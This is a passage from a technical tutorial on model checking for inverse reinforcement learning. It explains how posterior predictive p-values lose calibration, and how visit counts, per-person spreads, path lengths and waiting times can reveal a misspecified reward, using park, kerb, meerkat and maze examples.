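If the reward weights were known, the variance of the simulated $T$ would be $\sigma^2/n$. Uncertainty about the weights increases it. The gradient of the model's average of $t$ with respect to the weights is $c$, by the same kind of calculation that gave the feature expectation as the gradient of $\log Z$. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the posterior covariance of the weights is about $V^{-1}/n$. Uncertainty about the weights therefore adds about $c^\top V^{-1}c/n = R^2\sigma^2/n$, which brings the total variance to about $(1+R^2)\sigma^2/n$.

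When the observed feature counts differ from their true expectation by $\Delta$, the fitted weights shift by about $V^{-1}\Delta$ and the model's average of $t$ shifts by $c^\top V^{-1}\Delta$. This is the shift in $T$ that the regression would predict from the feature counts. The gap between $T$ and the model's average is therefore the residual of the regression, with variance $(1-R^2)\sigma^2/n$.

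The check's z-score is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the simulated values. Under a correct model, it therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{1+R^2}}$$

instead of 1. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, proved this for parametric models in general, assuming independent observations and a statistic that is approximately normal in large samples.

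The table shows the consequences for a two-sided test at a nominal 5% level, which rejects when the p-value is below 0.025 or above 0.975. The fourth column assumes a misfit that a calibrated test on the same statistic would detect 80% of the time. The last column gives the value that the p-value falls below 2.5% of the time when the model is correct.

| $R^2$ | SD of z-score | Rejects a correct model | Detects the misfit | Equivalent of 0.025 |
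|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 80% | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.1% | 61% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.07% | 28% | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |

The bottom row is the matched statistic. The checks in the rows above it are more misleading because they can fail in principle, so a pass looks like evidence.

One example from Robins and colleagues has a direct counterpart in IRL. They fit a regression with one explanatory variable and test it with a statistic based on a second, omitted one. If the two variables have correlation $\rho$, then $R^2 = \rho^2$. Suppose an analyst fits a weight on grass and then checks the number of steps in the sun. If the sunny parts of the park are mostly lawn, and the counts of grass and sunny steps have a correlation of 0.9 across trajectories, then $R^2$ is 0.81 and the z-score has a standard deviation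 of only 0.32. Even if the walker loves the sun and doesn't care about grass, the fitted grass weight will reproduce most of the sunny steps.

Robins and colleagues also show that simulating from the single best estimate of the weights weakens the check less than simulating from the posterior, even though the best estimate ignores uncertainty about the weights. The standard deviation of the z-score is then $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, or 0.71 instead of 0.58 at $R^2 = 0.5$. Bayarri and Castellanos explain that using the data twice makes the gap too small, ignoring the uncertainty makes the spread narrower, and these two errors partly cancel.

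Letting the statistic depend on the weights doesn't fix the problem either. In the kerb check, subtracting the number of quick crossers that each posterior draw predicts leaves the p-value unchanged, because the same amount is taken from the observed and simulated counts.

### Estimating R-squared by simulation

The analyst needs no algebra to find $R^2$. For a statistic that is an average over trajectories:

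1. Fix the reward weights at their best estimate and simulate several thousand trajectories.
2. Record the statistic and all the feature counts for each trajectory.
3. Regress the statistic on the feature counts and read off the $R^2$ of the regression.

Some statistics, such as a standard deviation, are defined only for a whole data set. For these, each row of the regression is a simulated data set the same size as the observed one, and the explanatory variables are its total feature counts.

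The number of simulations matters when the reward has many features, because a regression on $k$ features and $N$ rows gives an $R^2$ of about $k/N$ even for a statistic unrelated to them. With the 22 features of the taxi model and 200 rows, that is 0.11. Adjusted $R^2$ corrects for this inflation, and using more rows reduces it.

The replicated data sets from the check can also serve as rows in the regression, but they need a different formula. Their weights vary from draw to draw, which moves the statistic and the feature counts together and inflates the regression's $R^2$ to $2R^2/(1+R^2)$, so a true value of 0.5 becomes 0.67. The standard deviation of the z-score is the square root of one minus the inflated value, which equals $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/(1+R^2)}$.

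Feature counts are the right explanatory variables for maximum-entropy IRL with predictable outcomes. For another likelihood, such as Ramachandran and Amir's softmax over optimal values, the right variables are the gradient of each trajectory's log-probability with respect to the weights. In maximum-entropy IRL, this gradient is the feature counts minus their expectation. A neural reward may have too many weights to regress on the full gradient. Regressing on the last layer's activations, summed over each trajectory, then gives a lower bound on $R^2$, because adding the gradients for the other layers can't lower it.

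### Three statistics at the kerb

The model's only feature at the kerb is waiting time, in seconds, so $R^2$ is the squared correlation with waiting time. The z-scores below are large-sample approximations. The last column divides each z-score by its standard deviation under a correct model.

| Statistic | Observed | Fitted model | $R^2$ | z-score | Rescaled z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share crossing within 3 seconds | 0 | 0.271 | 0.27 | −3.8 | −5.0 |
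| Standard deviation of waits | 2 s | 9.49 s | 0.50 | −3.2 | −5.6 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.003 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

Fifty waits this regular are so unlike what the model predicts that the model fails every check. With fewer people or a subtler fault, the differences between the rows would determine whether it passed.

The second and third rows show the same gap in the data. Because the fit has matched the mean at 10 seconds, dividing by the mean does not change how far the observed waits are from the model, but it does change the spread of the simulations. Under this model the standard deviation of the waits is always about 95% of their mean, so a replicated data set with longer waits on average also has more widely spread waits. Part of the variation in the simulated standard deviations therefore comes from variation in the mean, which the check cannot test. Division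 removes that part, and the z-score goes from −3.2 to −5.6.

These z-scores are useful for ranking statistics but give poor estimates of tail probabilities, so the final p-value should come from simulation. For example, a z-score of −3.8 corresponds to about 1 chance in 15,000, but the exact probability for that check is 1 in 1.2 million.

Statistics that change little when the fitted weights change are preferable, and sometimes a ratio can provide one. In the park, the number of route changes in 40 days has an $R^2$ of about one half, which is surprisingly high for a statistic about order. This is because a walker who splits the days evenly between two routes has more chances to switch than one who nearly always crosses the lawn. With $a$ lawn days and $b$ gravel days in random order, the expected number of changes is $2ab/40$. Dividing each data set's changes by its own value of $2ab/40$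 removes most of the dependence on the grass weight. For the observed 29 lawn days and 11 gravel days, the ratio is $4/15.95$, or about 0.25.

Robins and colleagues give a general method for cases with no natural ratio, which is to subtract from the statistic the part that the gradient of the log-likelihood predicts. For maximum-entropy IRL, this means using the coefficients $\beta$ from the regression above to test $T - \beta^\top \bar f$ instead of $T$. The share of quick crossers falls by 0.0243 for each extra second of mean wait, so the new statistic is the share plus 0.0243 times the mean wait. Its $R^2$ is zero at the fitted weights and its z-score is −5.0, the same as for the rescaled statistic, but it is harder to explain.

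### Recalibrating the p-value

An analyst can also keep the original statistic and correct the p-value by finding how rare that p-value is under the model:

1. Simulate a data set as if the model were true.
2. Fit the IRL model to it from scratch, run the whole check and record the p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report the share of recorded p-values that are at least as extreme as the real one.

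In step 1, Robins and colleagues simulate from the best estimate of the parameters. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulate from the prior instead, which makes the result exactly uniform when both the prior and the model are right.

The correction can reverse a comparison between models. Hjort and colleagues reanalysed the survival of European dippers, a river bird, from records of ringed birds recaptured over six years. A model with separate survival and capture probabilities for each year has 12 parameters and gave a p-value of 0.075. A model with constant probabilities has 2 parameters and gave 0.060, which makes it look marginally worse. After recalibration, the large model's p-value was 0.002 and the small model's was 0.022. The large model has enough parameters to follow almost any data set it generates, so only one of 500 data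 sets simulated from it gave a p-value below 0.075.

Recalibration takes considerable computation. If one check uses $A$ simulated data sets and the recalibration repeats it $B$ times, the total is $A \times B$ simulations. For IRL, fitting the model in each repeat usually takes more computation than the simulations. If sampling one posterior takes 10 minutes, 500 repeats take about three and a half days. Li and Huggins call the process computationally prohibitive in general. Robins and colleagues offer a much faster approximation, which divides the z-score by $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/(1+R^2)}$ and converts the result to a p-value. In large samples, this does the same job as the full simulation and requires only one regression.

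Recalibration cannot fix a matched statistic. At $R^2 = 1$, the version that needs less computation divides zero by zero. The full simulation is more misleading because it still returns a number. When the true p-value is one half for every data set, an estimate from $J$ replicated data sets differs from one half only by chance, like the share of heads in $J$ tosses of a fair coin. Recalibration then only ranks one chance error among others. Moran and colleagues demonstrate this with a normal model with unknown mean, using the sample mean as the statistic. The recalibrated p-values were uniform both when the data were normal and when they came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the check was perfectly calibrated but had no power.

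A flexible model can weaken a check in a similar way even without an exact match. Moran and colleagues fitted 100 regression coefficients to 50 observations and measured the total squared error. When the prior was too wide to constrain the coefficients, neither form of recalibration detected the overfitting, but a check against held-out data did. A neural reward fitted to a few dozen trajectories carries much the same risk.

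### Whether p-values should be uniform

Statisticians disagree about whether it is a defect for posterior predictive p-values to cluster around one half. Gelman (2013) argues in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform* that it often isn't. On this view, a posterior predictive p-value is a probability statement about future data. It doesn't need a uniform distribution, just as a Bayesian posterior interval doesn't need the guaranteed coverage of a confidence interval. Gelman does not aim to maximise the chance of rejecting a false model, since all models in practical use are false. He wants the check to find where a fitted model's predictions depart from the data, and it should not reject the model if they don't.

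His first example has one observation, 500, from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation 1. The prior for the mean is normal, centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 100, so the observation is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, but recalibrating it against the prior gives 0.0000003. Yet the posterior estimate of the mean is 499.95, which is a good estimate. If the analyst widens the prior to a standard deviation of 5,000, the posterior hardly changes, but the recalibrated value rises to about 0.46. Recalibration tests the prior, which has almost no influence on the conclusions here.

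The opposing argument is that nobody can interpret a p-value without knowing its scale. Robins and colleagues compare it to a temperature of 30 degrees, which suits swimming in Celsius but skiing in Fahrenheit. In their regression example, a p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable if the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the fitted one. If their correlation is 0.99, the same p-value is equivalent to a z-score of 6.7, and the model clearly fails. Analysts rarely report this correlation, so readers cannot tell which case applies. Bayarri and Castellanos want a measure of surprise that casual users, who assume p-values are uniform, will not misread. They say they do not want fixed error rates or automatic rejection.

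In *P values for composite null models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) proposed replacing the posterior with one that excludes the information in the statistic, then simulating from that. Robins and colleagues proved that the resulting p-values are uniform in large samples. To use the method for IRL, the analyst would have to estimate the statistic's probability density by simulation at every candidate set of weights. The method also fails at $R^2 = 1$, though in a different way. Removing a sufficient statistic leaves no information from which to learn the weights, so the check becomes a test of the prior.

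In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the speed of light. In a textbook, Gelman and co-authors checked whether the middle of their distribution was symmetric, as a normal model implies. They computed a p-value of 0.26 and concluded that sampling variation could easily explain any asymmetry. But Hjort and colleagues got 0.208 with more simulations. They then recalibrated that p-value under a very weak prior, which lowered it to 0.067, and called the result borderline.

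For matched statistics, Gelman's reading seems right, since no correction can turn a guaranteed match into evidence. For statistics in the middle of the range, the critics have the better case in IRL, because the analyst usually wants to interpret the reward, not just predict more walks. At $R^2 = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.13 correctly gives the share of repeats that would reach the observed value. But a correct model would give a p-value that far from one half, in either direction, only 5% of the time, and anyone who plans to treat the weights as a person's preferences should know that. Reporting $R^2$ next to the p-value gives the reader both facts.

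Gelman concedes in a second example that the raw p-value can be useless. Only 10 of 1,000 observations are available, the model fills in the other 990, and the analyst checks the skewness of the completed data. The check almost never rejects, however skewed the 10 real values are, because it mostly compares the model with itself. Recalibration works here, and so does computing the skewness from the 10 real values alone. Gelman recommends avoiding statistics that rely heavily on imputed data. The same problem arises in IRL when location records have gaps. If the fitted model fills in the missing stretches of each route, a statistic computed on the completed routes will agree with the simulations largely because the same model generated the filled-in stretches. The analyst should instead compute the statistic on the recorded stretches and remove the corresponding gaps from the simulated routes.

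## Visits and feature counts that reveal a missing or varying reward

If people care about something that the reward leaves out, simulated trajectories will usually include it too often or too rarely, so the direct check is to count it. Let $g(\tau)$ be the number of steps in a trajectory that have some property. If the property is being in a certain state, $g(\tau)$ is a visit count; if it is taking a certain action there, $g(\tau)$ is a state-action frequency. The property can also be a feature that the analyst left out of the reward, such as being in the sun. All of these are totals over steps, so the same theory covers them.

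### The gap as a score test

Suppose the analyst added $g$ to a maximum-entropy reward with weight $\mu$. The probability of a trajectory would then be proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau) + \mu\, g(\tau))$. The calculation that gave the gradient for the fitted features now gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu}\right|_{\mu=0} = n\big(\bar g - \mathbb{E}_\theta[g]\big).$$

The gap between the observed and predicted counts is therefore the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the new term's weight, when that weight is zero. If the gap is positive, a small bonus for $g$ would make the data more probable, and if it is negative, a small penalty would. *Inducing Features of Random Fields* (Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty, 1995) derives this slope for models of the same exponential form.

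A test based on such a slope is called a score test. It divides the gap by the standard deviation it would have if the model were correct, which is $\sqrt{(1-R^2)\sigma^2/n}$. The rescaled z-score from the kerb example is calculated the same way, so a rescaled check on an omitted feature is a score test for adding that feature.

Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, prefers predictive checks to tests for omitted variables, because those tests compare the fitted model with a larger one that may also be wrong. For feature counts, the two methods differ little, because both use the same gap between observed and predicted counts. A large gap is evidence against the fitted model even if the larger model is wrong. But it doesn't establish that people care about the feature $g$ itself, since people who seem to avoid grass may be avoiding mud or the dogs that play there.

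The identity is exact for maximum-entropy models when outcomes are predictable. When outcomes are random, chance also affects the gap. It affects the replicated trajectories too, so the check remains valid but loses some power. The gap is still a usable statistic under Ramachandran and Amir's softmax over optimal values, but it is no longer the slope of the log-likelihood.

### Two routes of equal length

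In another part of the park, two 10-step routes lead from a gate to a playground, one across grass and the other on gravel. An analyst fits a reward whose only feature is the number of steps, so the model predicts a 50/50 split whatever the weight on that feature.

In the data, 80 of 100 walks avoid the grass. The expected number under the model is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so $z = 6$. The raw p-value needs no correction. The number of steps is the same on every walk, so it explains none of the variation in route, and $R^2$ is zero.

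The analyst now adds a feature that is 1 if a walk crosses the grass and 0 otherwise. For a yes/no feature, Della Pietra and colleagues give the best weight in closed form:

$$\hat\mu = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the observed share and $q$ the predicted one. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the weight is $-\ln 4$, or about −1.39. The gravel route is then four times as probable as the grass route, which reproduces the 80/20 split exactly.

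The count of grass crossings is now a matched statistic, so testing the new term requires a different one.

### Comparing candidate features

One set of simulations is enough to check dozens of candidate features, such as shade, benches, slopes and noise, because each requires only a new count on the same trajectories. Della Pietra and colleagues likewise reuse one random sample for every candidate.

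The feature with the largest gap is not always the most useful. *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields* (2012), a paper on sequence-labelling models, reports that choosing features by slope worked less well than choosing them by gain, the improvement in log-likelihood at the feature's best weight. It suggests this is because "some initially-steep hills actually have lower peaks".

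For a yes/no feature, the gain per trajectory is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the model predicts that 50% of walks pass a bench and 1% pass a pond, but the observed shares are 60% and 5%. The bench has the larger gap, 0.10 against 0.04, but the gain is about 0.020 for the bench and 0.041 for the pond. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation also correctly ranks the pond first, with z-scores over 100 walks of 2 for the bench and 4 for the pond.

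Computing these gains with the other weights fixed is an approximation, as Della Pietra and colleagues acknowledge, and it undervalues features that resemble ones already in the reward. Refitting all the weights multiplies the gain by roughly $1/(1-R^2)$. That factor is more than five for steps in the sun, which had a correlation of 0.9 with steps on grass in the earlier example.

Della Pietra and colleagues built a model of English spelling by repeatedly adding the feature with the largest gain. Their first feature was lower-case letters. With only that feature, simulated strings such as "ijjiir" had about the right number of lower-case letters but looked nothing like English, so many other counts were left to test. After 1,000 features, the simulations included "homes" and "thing", along with near-words such as "reloverated".

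### When people differ

The 100 walks to the playground came from 20 people who walked 5 times each. Suppose 16 of them always took the gravel and 4 always crossed the grass. The refitted model passes the check on the pooled count, because it reproduces the 80/20 split. But it treats every walk as a separate draw with the same probabilities, so the chance that one person takes the same route five times is

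$$0.8^5 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The model therefore predicts 6 or 7 consistent people, but the data contain 20. At the fitted penalty, the probability of seeing 20 is about 1 in 5 billion.

The spread of the per-person counts is itself a score test, this time for a reward that varies. Let $F_i$ be the number of times person $i$ crosses the grass. If the grass weight varies between people with a small variance $v$, the slope of the log-likelihood at $v = 0$ is

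$$\frac12\sum_i \Big[\big(F_i - \mathbb{E}_\theta[F_i]\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}_\theta(F_i)\Big].$$

The slope is positive when people differ more than the model predicts. Here the model predicts a mean of one crossing per person, with a variance of 0.8. The squared differences add up to 80 instead of the expected 16, so the variance of the counts is five times what the model predicts.

This also changes what the original $z = 6$ means. It was a valid reason to reject a model with independent 50/50 choices, but it was too large as a measure of the evidence that people in general avoid grass, because five identical walks by one person provide little more information than one. If we count people instead of walks, 16 of 20 chose the gravel when 10 would be expected, and $z$ falls to 2.7.

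The per-person check cannot distinguish differences in taste from each person picking a route once and sticking to it. Statistics of order and timing can sometimes separate these explanations, but only if people occasionally switch routes.

### Splitting counts by place and time

A pooled fit matches a feature's total across all the data, but not necessarily its total within each group of walks or steps. The difference between a group's observed and predicted totals is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a separate weight for that group.

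| Count of grass steps split by | Reward term that would close the gap | Possible reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A separate grass weight for each person | Different tastes, or habit |
| Starting point | A grass weight that depends on the gate | Different people use each gate |
| Region | A separate weight for each lawn | One lawn is muddy |
| Early and late steps in a walk | A grass weight that changes during the walk | Tiredness |
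| Early and late walks | A grass weight that changes over days | Learning, or the weather |

When the fit matches the total, the gaps sum to zero across groups. With two groups, a surplus in one equals the deficit in the other, so the two gaps provide only one piece of evidence.

A group's count is also part of the total that the fit has matched. If the model predicts the same behaviour for every walk, the $R^2$ of a group's count equals the group's share of the walks. For the first half of the walks it is 0.5, which makes the raw check much weaker than a calibrated one. The difference between the two groups' averages avoids this problem because a change in the grass weight moves both averages equally, giving the difference an $R^2$ of zero.

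Brathwaite applied such checks to a survey in which 4,654 households each chose among six vehicles. In the model, the probability of choosing a vehicle is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its attributes, as in maximum-entropy IRL with a single decision. The model passed a check on the log-likelihood, with 52% of simulations below the observed value. But 835 households chose a regular car that cost 2 cents a mile to run, and 96% of simulations had fewer such households, although the model already included running cost. The misfits often differed by fuel and body type, so Brathwaite let the weights on price, range and several other attributes depend on the type of vehicle.

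The splits raised the number of weights from 21 to 89. Afterwards, 86% of simulations had fewer than 835 such households, and many of the other misfits shrank. The log-likelihood on held-out data rose from −741.2 to −739.7. So the splits captured real structure but only slightly improved predictions for individual households.

Rewards can also change within an episode. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, studied 200 trajectories of water-deprived mice in a maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. They fitted a model that can switch between reward functions. It predicted held-out behaviour better with two rewards than with one. The mice headed for the water under the reward labelled "thirsty", and went back to the entrance and stayed there under the one labelled "tired". The thirsty reward was more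 probable early in a trajectory and the tired one later.

Extra rewards helped only a little with a rival method in which the reward changes smoothly, so the size of the benefit depends on the fitting method. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) divide behaviour in the same maze into seeking water, seeking home and exploring, and consider a single reward inadequate to cover all three.

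A model with one fixed reward could match the total visits to the water and to the entrance yet get their timing wrong. Comparing visits to the water in the first half of each observed trajectory with those in the first half of simulated trajectories would expose this. The halves must match because mice enter the maze from their home cage, so even a correct model with a fixed reward predicts different visits early and late.

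### Maps of state visitation

A visitation map shows the number of visits to each state. Subtract the average simulated map from the observed one, and the difference at each state is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward there. Its sign shows whether a bonus or a penalty at that state would raise the likelihood. If the reward has a separate weight for every state, fitting the model already makes these differences close to zero.

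A model fitted to match the total visits to each state can still be tested on the share of trajectories that enter a state at least once. A hundred visits to a bench might come from a hundred people passing it or from one person sitting there for a hundred steps. The fit matches the hundred visits but not the number of people who made them. Counting people also prevents one long stay from dominating the map of visits.

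**Dependence between visits.** Visits in the same walk are not separate pieces of evidence, because a walk covers a whole route. Each of the two routes from the gate to the playground has 9 states of its own. Before the analyst adds the grass penalty, all 18 states have a z-score of 6 or −6, but these scores reflect a single choice at the gate. An analyst who added up the squared z-scores and treated the states as independent would reject a correct model about 20% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Comparing the data with replicated trajectories avoids this error because simulated walks also cover whole routes. The share of each action among the visits to each state helps locate the misfit, and here only the gate would stand out.

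A map also discards which visits belong to the same person. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept that information in a study of visitors to a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. For each pair of exhibits, they correlated how close visitors came to one with how close they came to the other. They used these correlations to test whether interactions between exhibits in the fitted reward also appeared in behaviour. Because the 78 pairs share 13 exhibits and so are not independent, the researchers judged significance by shuffling the exhibit labels 10,000 times. In a predictive check, an analyst could compute the same correlations for simulated visitors. A model could reproduce the popularity of every exhibit and still fail this check if some visitors seek out one set of exhibits and others seek out another.

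**Bin size.** Rusu and colleagues had 26 recorded trajectories and divided the floor into cells 0.3 metres wide. A room 9 metres square would have 900 such cells, most with too few visitors for a cell-by-cell comparison. Larger cells are less noisy but can hide a detour around a single object. Brathwaite faces the same trade-off when grouping predicted probabilities, finds ten groups usually adequate, and recommends trying more and fewer. Map cells should be no smaller than the tracking error. Meaningful regions, such as the area in front of each exhibit, are often better than a regular grid.

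Suppose 500 states each have an expected count of 0.01 visits in a data set the size of the observed one. The model expects about 5 visits to these states in total, so a single visit to one of them is unsurprising. Pooling the states into one region gives a more useful statistic. If the data contained 20 visits to that region by different people, the model would be missing something that draws people to places that it rates as unattractive.

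**Distance between maps.** A single number for the whole map requires a choice about which differences matter.

| Distance | Differences that count most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of absolute differences in visit shares | Those in busy states | Ignores how far apart the states are |
| Sum of squared differences divided by expected visits | Those in rare states | One unexpected visit can dominate |
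| Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed map from the simulated one | Visits where the model expects few | Infinite if the simulations never enter a state that people visited |
| Earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one map into the other | Visits far from where the model puts them | Needs a distance between states that respects walls |

A single visit to the state with an expected count of 0.01 adds 98 to the second of these distances. The earth mover's distance is a good choice when positions are noisy, because recording a visit one cell away from its true position changes the distance very little.

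Even for a correct model, every distance will be above zero. For the 100 walks to the playground, the first distance in the table is 30% between the observed map and the map the 50/50 model predicts, but data sets simulated from that model differ from its average map by only about 4%.

### The meerkat study

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares visitation for real and simulated meerkats. The data came from twenty 12-minute videos of a group in a zoo. The state recorded which of 10 zones an animal was in and how many others were near or far. The 25 actions were 15 behaviours and 10 moves between zones. The researchers cut the records into 30-step trajectories and fitted one policy for all the animals.

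Nobody knows a meerkat's true reward, so researchers tested their algorithm, PIRO, by comparing how often real and simulated meerkats visited each zone. PIRO had the lowest weighted mean error of the methods they tried, and they concluded that it can reproduce meerkat trajectories "with high similarity".

PIRO adjusts the reward to bring the real and simulated averages of the reward's gradient together, subject to a penalty on large updates. For a neural reward, this means matching the real and simulated totals of the last layer's activations. With only 10 zones in the state, a linear combination of those activations could probably approximate the visits to each zone, in which case the fit has already nearly matched the map. The low error then mainly shows that PIRO came closer than its rivals to a target it was trained to match. That is relevant to a paper about stable optimisation, but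 it is weak evidence that the inferred reward explains the animals' behaviour.

The appendix describing the study mentions no held-out videos. It also gives no error for data sets simulated from the fitted model, so a reader cannot judge whether the remaining error is larger than chance would produce. Similar maps also do not imply similar trajectories, because an animal that shuttles between the mound and the foraging area can have the same zone totals as two animals, one staying in each area.

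The same videos would allow a harder test, because the annotators gave each animal an identifier that lasts throughout a sequence. An analyst could count each meerkat's zone visits and compare the spread of those counts across animals with the spread in simulations. The fit assumes that all the animals share one policy, and it does not try to match the individual counts. If some meerkats habitually stay on the mound while others forage, the pooled map could look right even though the individual counts would vary more than in the simulations.

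## Path length, order and timing that reveal a wrong model of decision-making

The meerkat example, in which one animal shuttling between two zones gives the same map as two animals that stay put, is a case of a general result. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved that, under mild conditions, any policy, including one that depends on the past, can be matched by a memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the original does. A model can therefore match every visit count and still be wrong about how people use the past. Detecting this error requires statistics that depend on how the steps are arranged within a trajectory, such as its length, its loops, the order of visits and the time spent waiting.

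Their simplest example has one state and two actions, stay or leave. An agent that stays nine times and then leaves always takes 10 steps. Like the kerb model, the memoryless policy with the same averages leaves with probability 0.1 at every step, so its episodes also average 10 steps but vary widely in length. A single memoryless policy can also reproduce the pooled visits when every episode comes from a different person with a different policy.

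### Whether a new reward could close the gap

Many IRL models turn a reward on states and actions into a stationary policy, whose action probabilities in a given state never change. Laroche and colleagues' result implies that only one stationary policy produces the observed visits. That policy takes each action in each state as often as people did, so it can be computed from a table of counts without IRL.

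If the fitted model produces too many loops, the analyst can check whether a richer reward could help by simulating trajectories from the copy and counting their loops. If the copy also produces too many, no reward on the existing states and actions can match both the loops and the visits. If the copy produces about the right number, a richer reward could repair the model, because a reward with a separate weight for every state and action reproduces the copy. In states that people visited only once or twice, the copy repeats what they did, so the analyst should group rare states first.

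Changing the state can let a reward penalize U-turns. If the state is a street corner, the model gives walkers arriving from the north and from the south the same chance of going north next, and a penalty on walking north would affect both. If the state is instead the street the walker is on, turning back is a separate action and can have its own penalty. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) reports that studies of route choice often add such a penalty. Recursive logit is transport researchers' name for a route-choice model with the same form as maximum-entropy IRL.

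Each statistic in the table is sensitive mainly to one assumption, although other faults can affect it too.

| Statistic | Assumption it tests | Sign of trouble | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and upper tail of path length | Choice noise is independent at each step | Fewer very long paths than in simulations | Put the number of steps taken in the state |
| Path length divided by the shortest possible | People plan all the way to the goal | Long detours where the best route starts in the wrong direction | A discount or a shorter planning horizon |
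| Revisits, loops and U-turns | The state holds everything people remember | People rarely return to places they have just left | Put the previous location, or places already searched, in the state |
| Runs of repeated actions | Choice noise is independent at each step | Runs longer than in simulations | Put the previous action in the state |
| Same choice on returning to a state | Errors do not persist | People repeat themselves more than simulations do | Give each person a policy of their own |
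| Order of visits | One reward covers the whole episode, and all episodes | People visit places in a regular order that simulations lack | Several rewards, with switching between them |
| Time before acting | The policy does not depend on time already spent | Few very short waits | Put elapsed time or stages in the state |

### Waiting times

Suppose that people sit on a park bench for 8 minutes on average, and that the model has one state for sitting there and one decision per minute. Under a stationary policy, a person gets up with the same probability $p$ each minute, so the chance of a stay of $k$ minutes is

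$$P(k) = p\,(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

This is the same geometric distribution that failed in the kerb example. Its most common value is always the shortest. Matching the mean of 8 minutes sets $p$ to 1/8, so the model predicts that 12.5% of people get up after one minute. If hardly anybody does, the model doesn't account for time or for what the person has been doing.

Differences between people cannot explain a shortage of short stays. If half the people stay 4 minutes on average and half stay 12, the share who leave after one minute rises to 16.7%, and the standard deviation rises from 7.5 minutes to 9.4. Any mixture of stationary policies with the same overall mean as a single policy has at least as many one-minute stays and at least as wide a spread. An excess of both short and long stays can come from either memory or differences between people.

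The state may not need a full clock. Suppose people sit and eat a sandwich, then rest, and each stage averages 4 minutes. If the state records whether the sandwich is finished, the total stay still averages 8 minutes, but its standard deviation falls to 4.9 minutes and the share who leave within 2 minutes falls from 23% to 6%. The analyst can check whether two stages are enough by plotting, for each minute, the share of people still sitting who get up. The plot is flat for a single stationary state, but starts at zero and climbs for two stages.

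A model with a fixed time limit is a partial exception, because its policy can depend on the time left. Snoswell and colleagues describe the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories as a non-stationary policy for this reason. The limit makes little difference to a simple wait, though. If getting up ends the episode and every minute of sitting has the same reward, the probability of a stay rises or falls steadily with its length, so the most common stay is either the shortest or the longest allowed.

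### Why maximum entropy produces long paths

Maximum-entropy IRL gives each long path a low probability, but an open space contains a huge number of long paths. On a lawn divided into squares, for example, 252 routes of the minimum length, 10 steps, lead to a destination five squares east and five squares north. If the lawn has no edges, 10,080 routes first reach the destination at step 12, and 262,920 at step 14.

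With a reward of −2 per step, a particular 12-step route is $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, as probable as a particular 10-step route. But there are 40 times as many 12-step routes, so together they are 73% as probable as the 10-step routes. The simulated walks average 11.9 steps; 56% are longer than necessary, and 9% take 16 steps or more.

Suppose 100 real walks consist of 20 with 10 steps, 65 with 12 and 15 with 14. Their mean is also 11.9, so fitting the cost per step gives a value of about 2, and the check on mean length passes. But none of the real walks reaches 16 steps, and the chance of that happening in 100 simulated walks is about 1 in 17,000. Raising the cost per step would shorten the tail but also make the mean too low.

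If the penalty per step is too small, the weights of all possible routes add up to infinity and the model has no valid probabilities. On the edgeless lawn, this happens when the penalty is below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, because the number of routes eventually grows about fourfold with each extra step. Oyama gives the general condition that the matrix of exponentiated rewards for moving between neighbouring places must have all its eigenvalues below one in absolute value. A fitted model close to this limit will produce very long simulated paths.

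Oyama's remedy is to add the number of choices made so far to the state, set a maximum, and rule out places from which the traveller could no longer reach the destination within that maximum. Modelled travellers near the maximum then head more directly for the destination. On pedestrian data, this version fitted and predicted better than the original because it excluded large detours and many loops.

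A cap on path length can also make a check uninformative. Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm sets the maximum length to that of the longest demonstration. If an analyst simulates with the same cap, no simulated path can be longer than the longest observed one, so the check cannot show whether the model would produce overly long, wandering paths without the cap. The share of paths near the cap is a better statistic.

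### Loops and short-sighted planning

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that a network with cycles contains infinitely many paths and that recursive logit gives a positive probability to every way out of a junction. A simulated walker can therefore go round the same block twice. Someone searching for a lost glove would avoid ground already covered, and someone who is lost might circle. Counting revisits distinguishes both people's paths from the model's, provided that the simulated walkers start from the same places.

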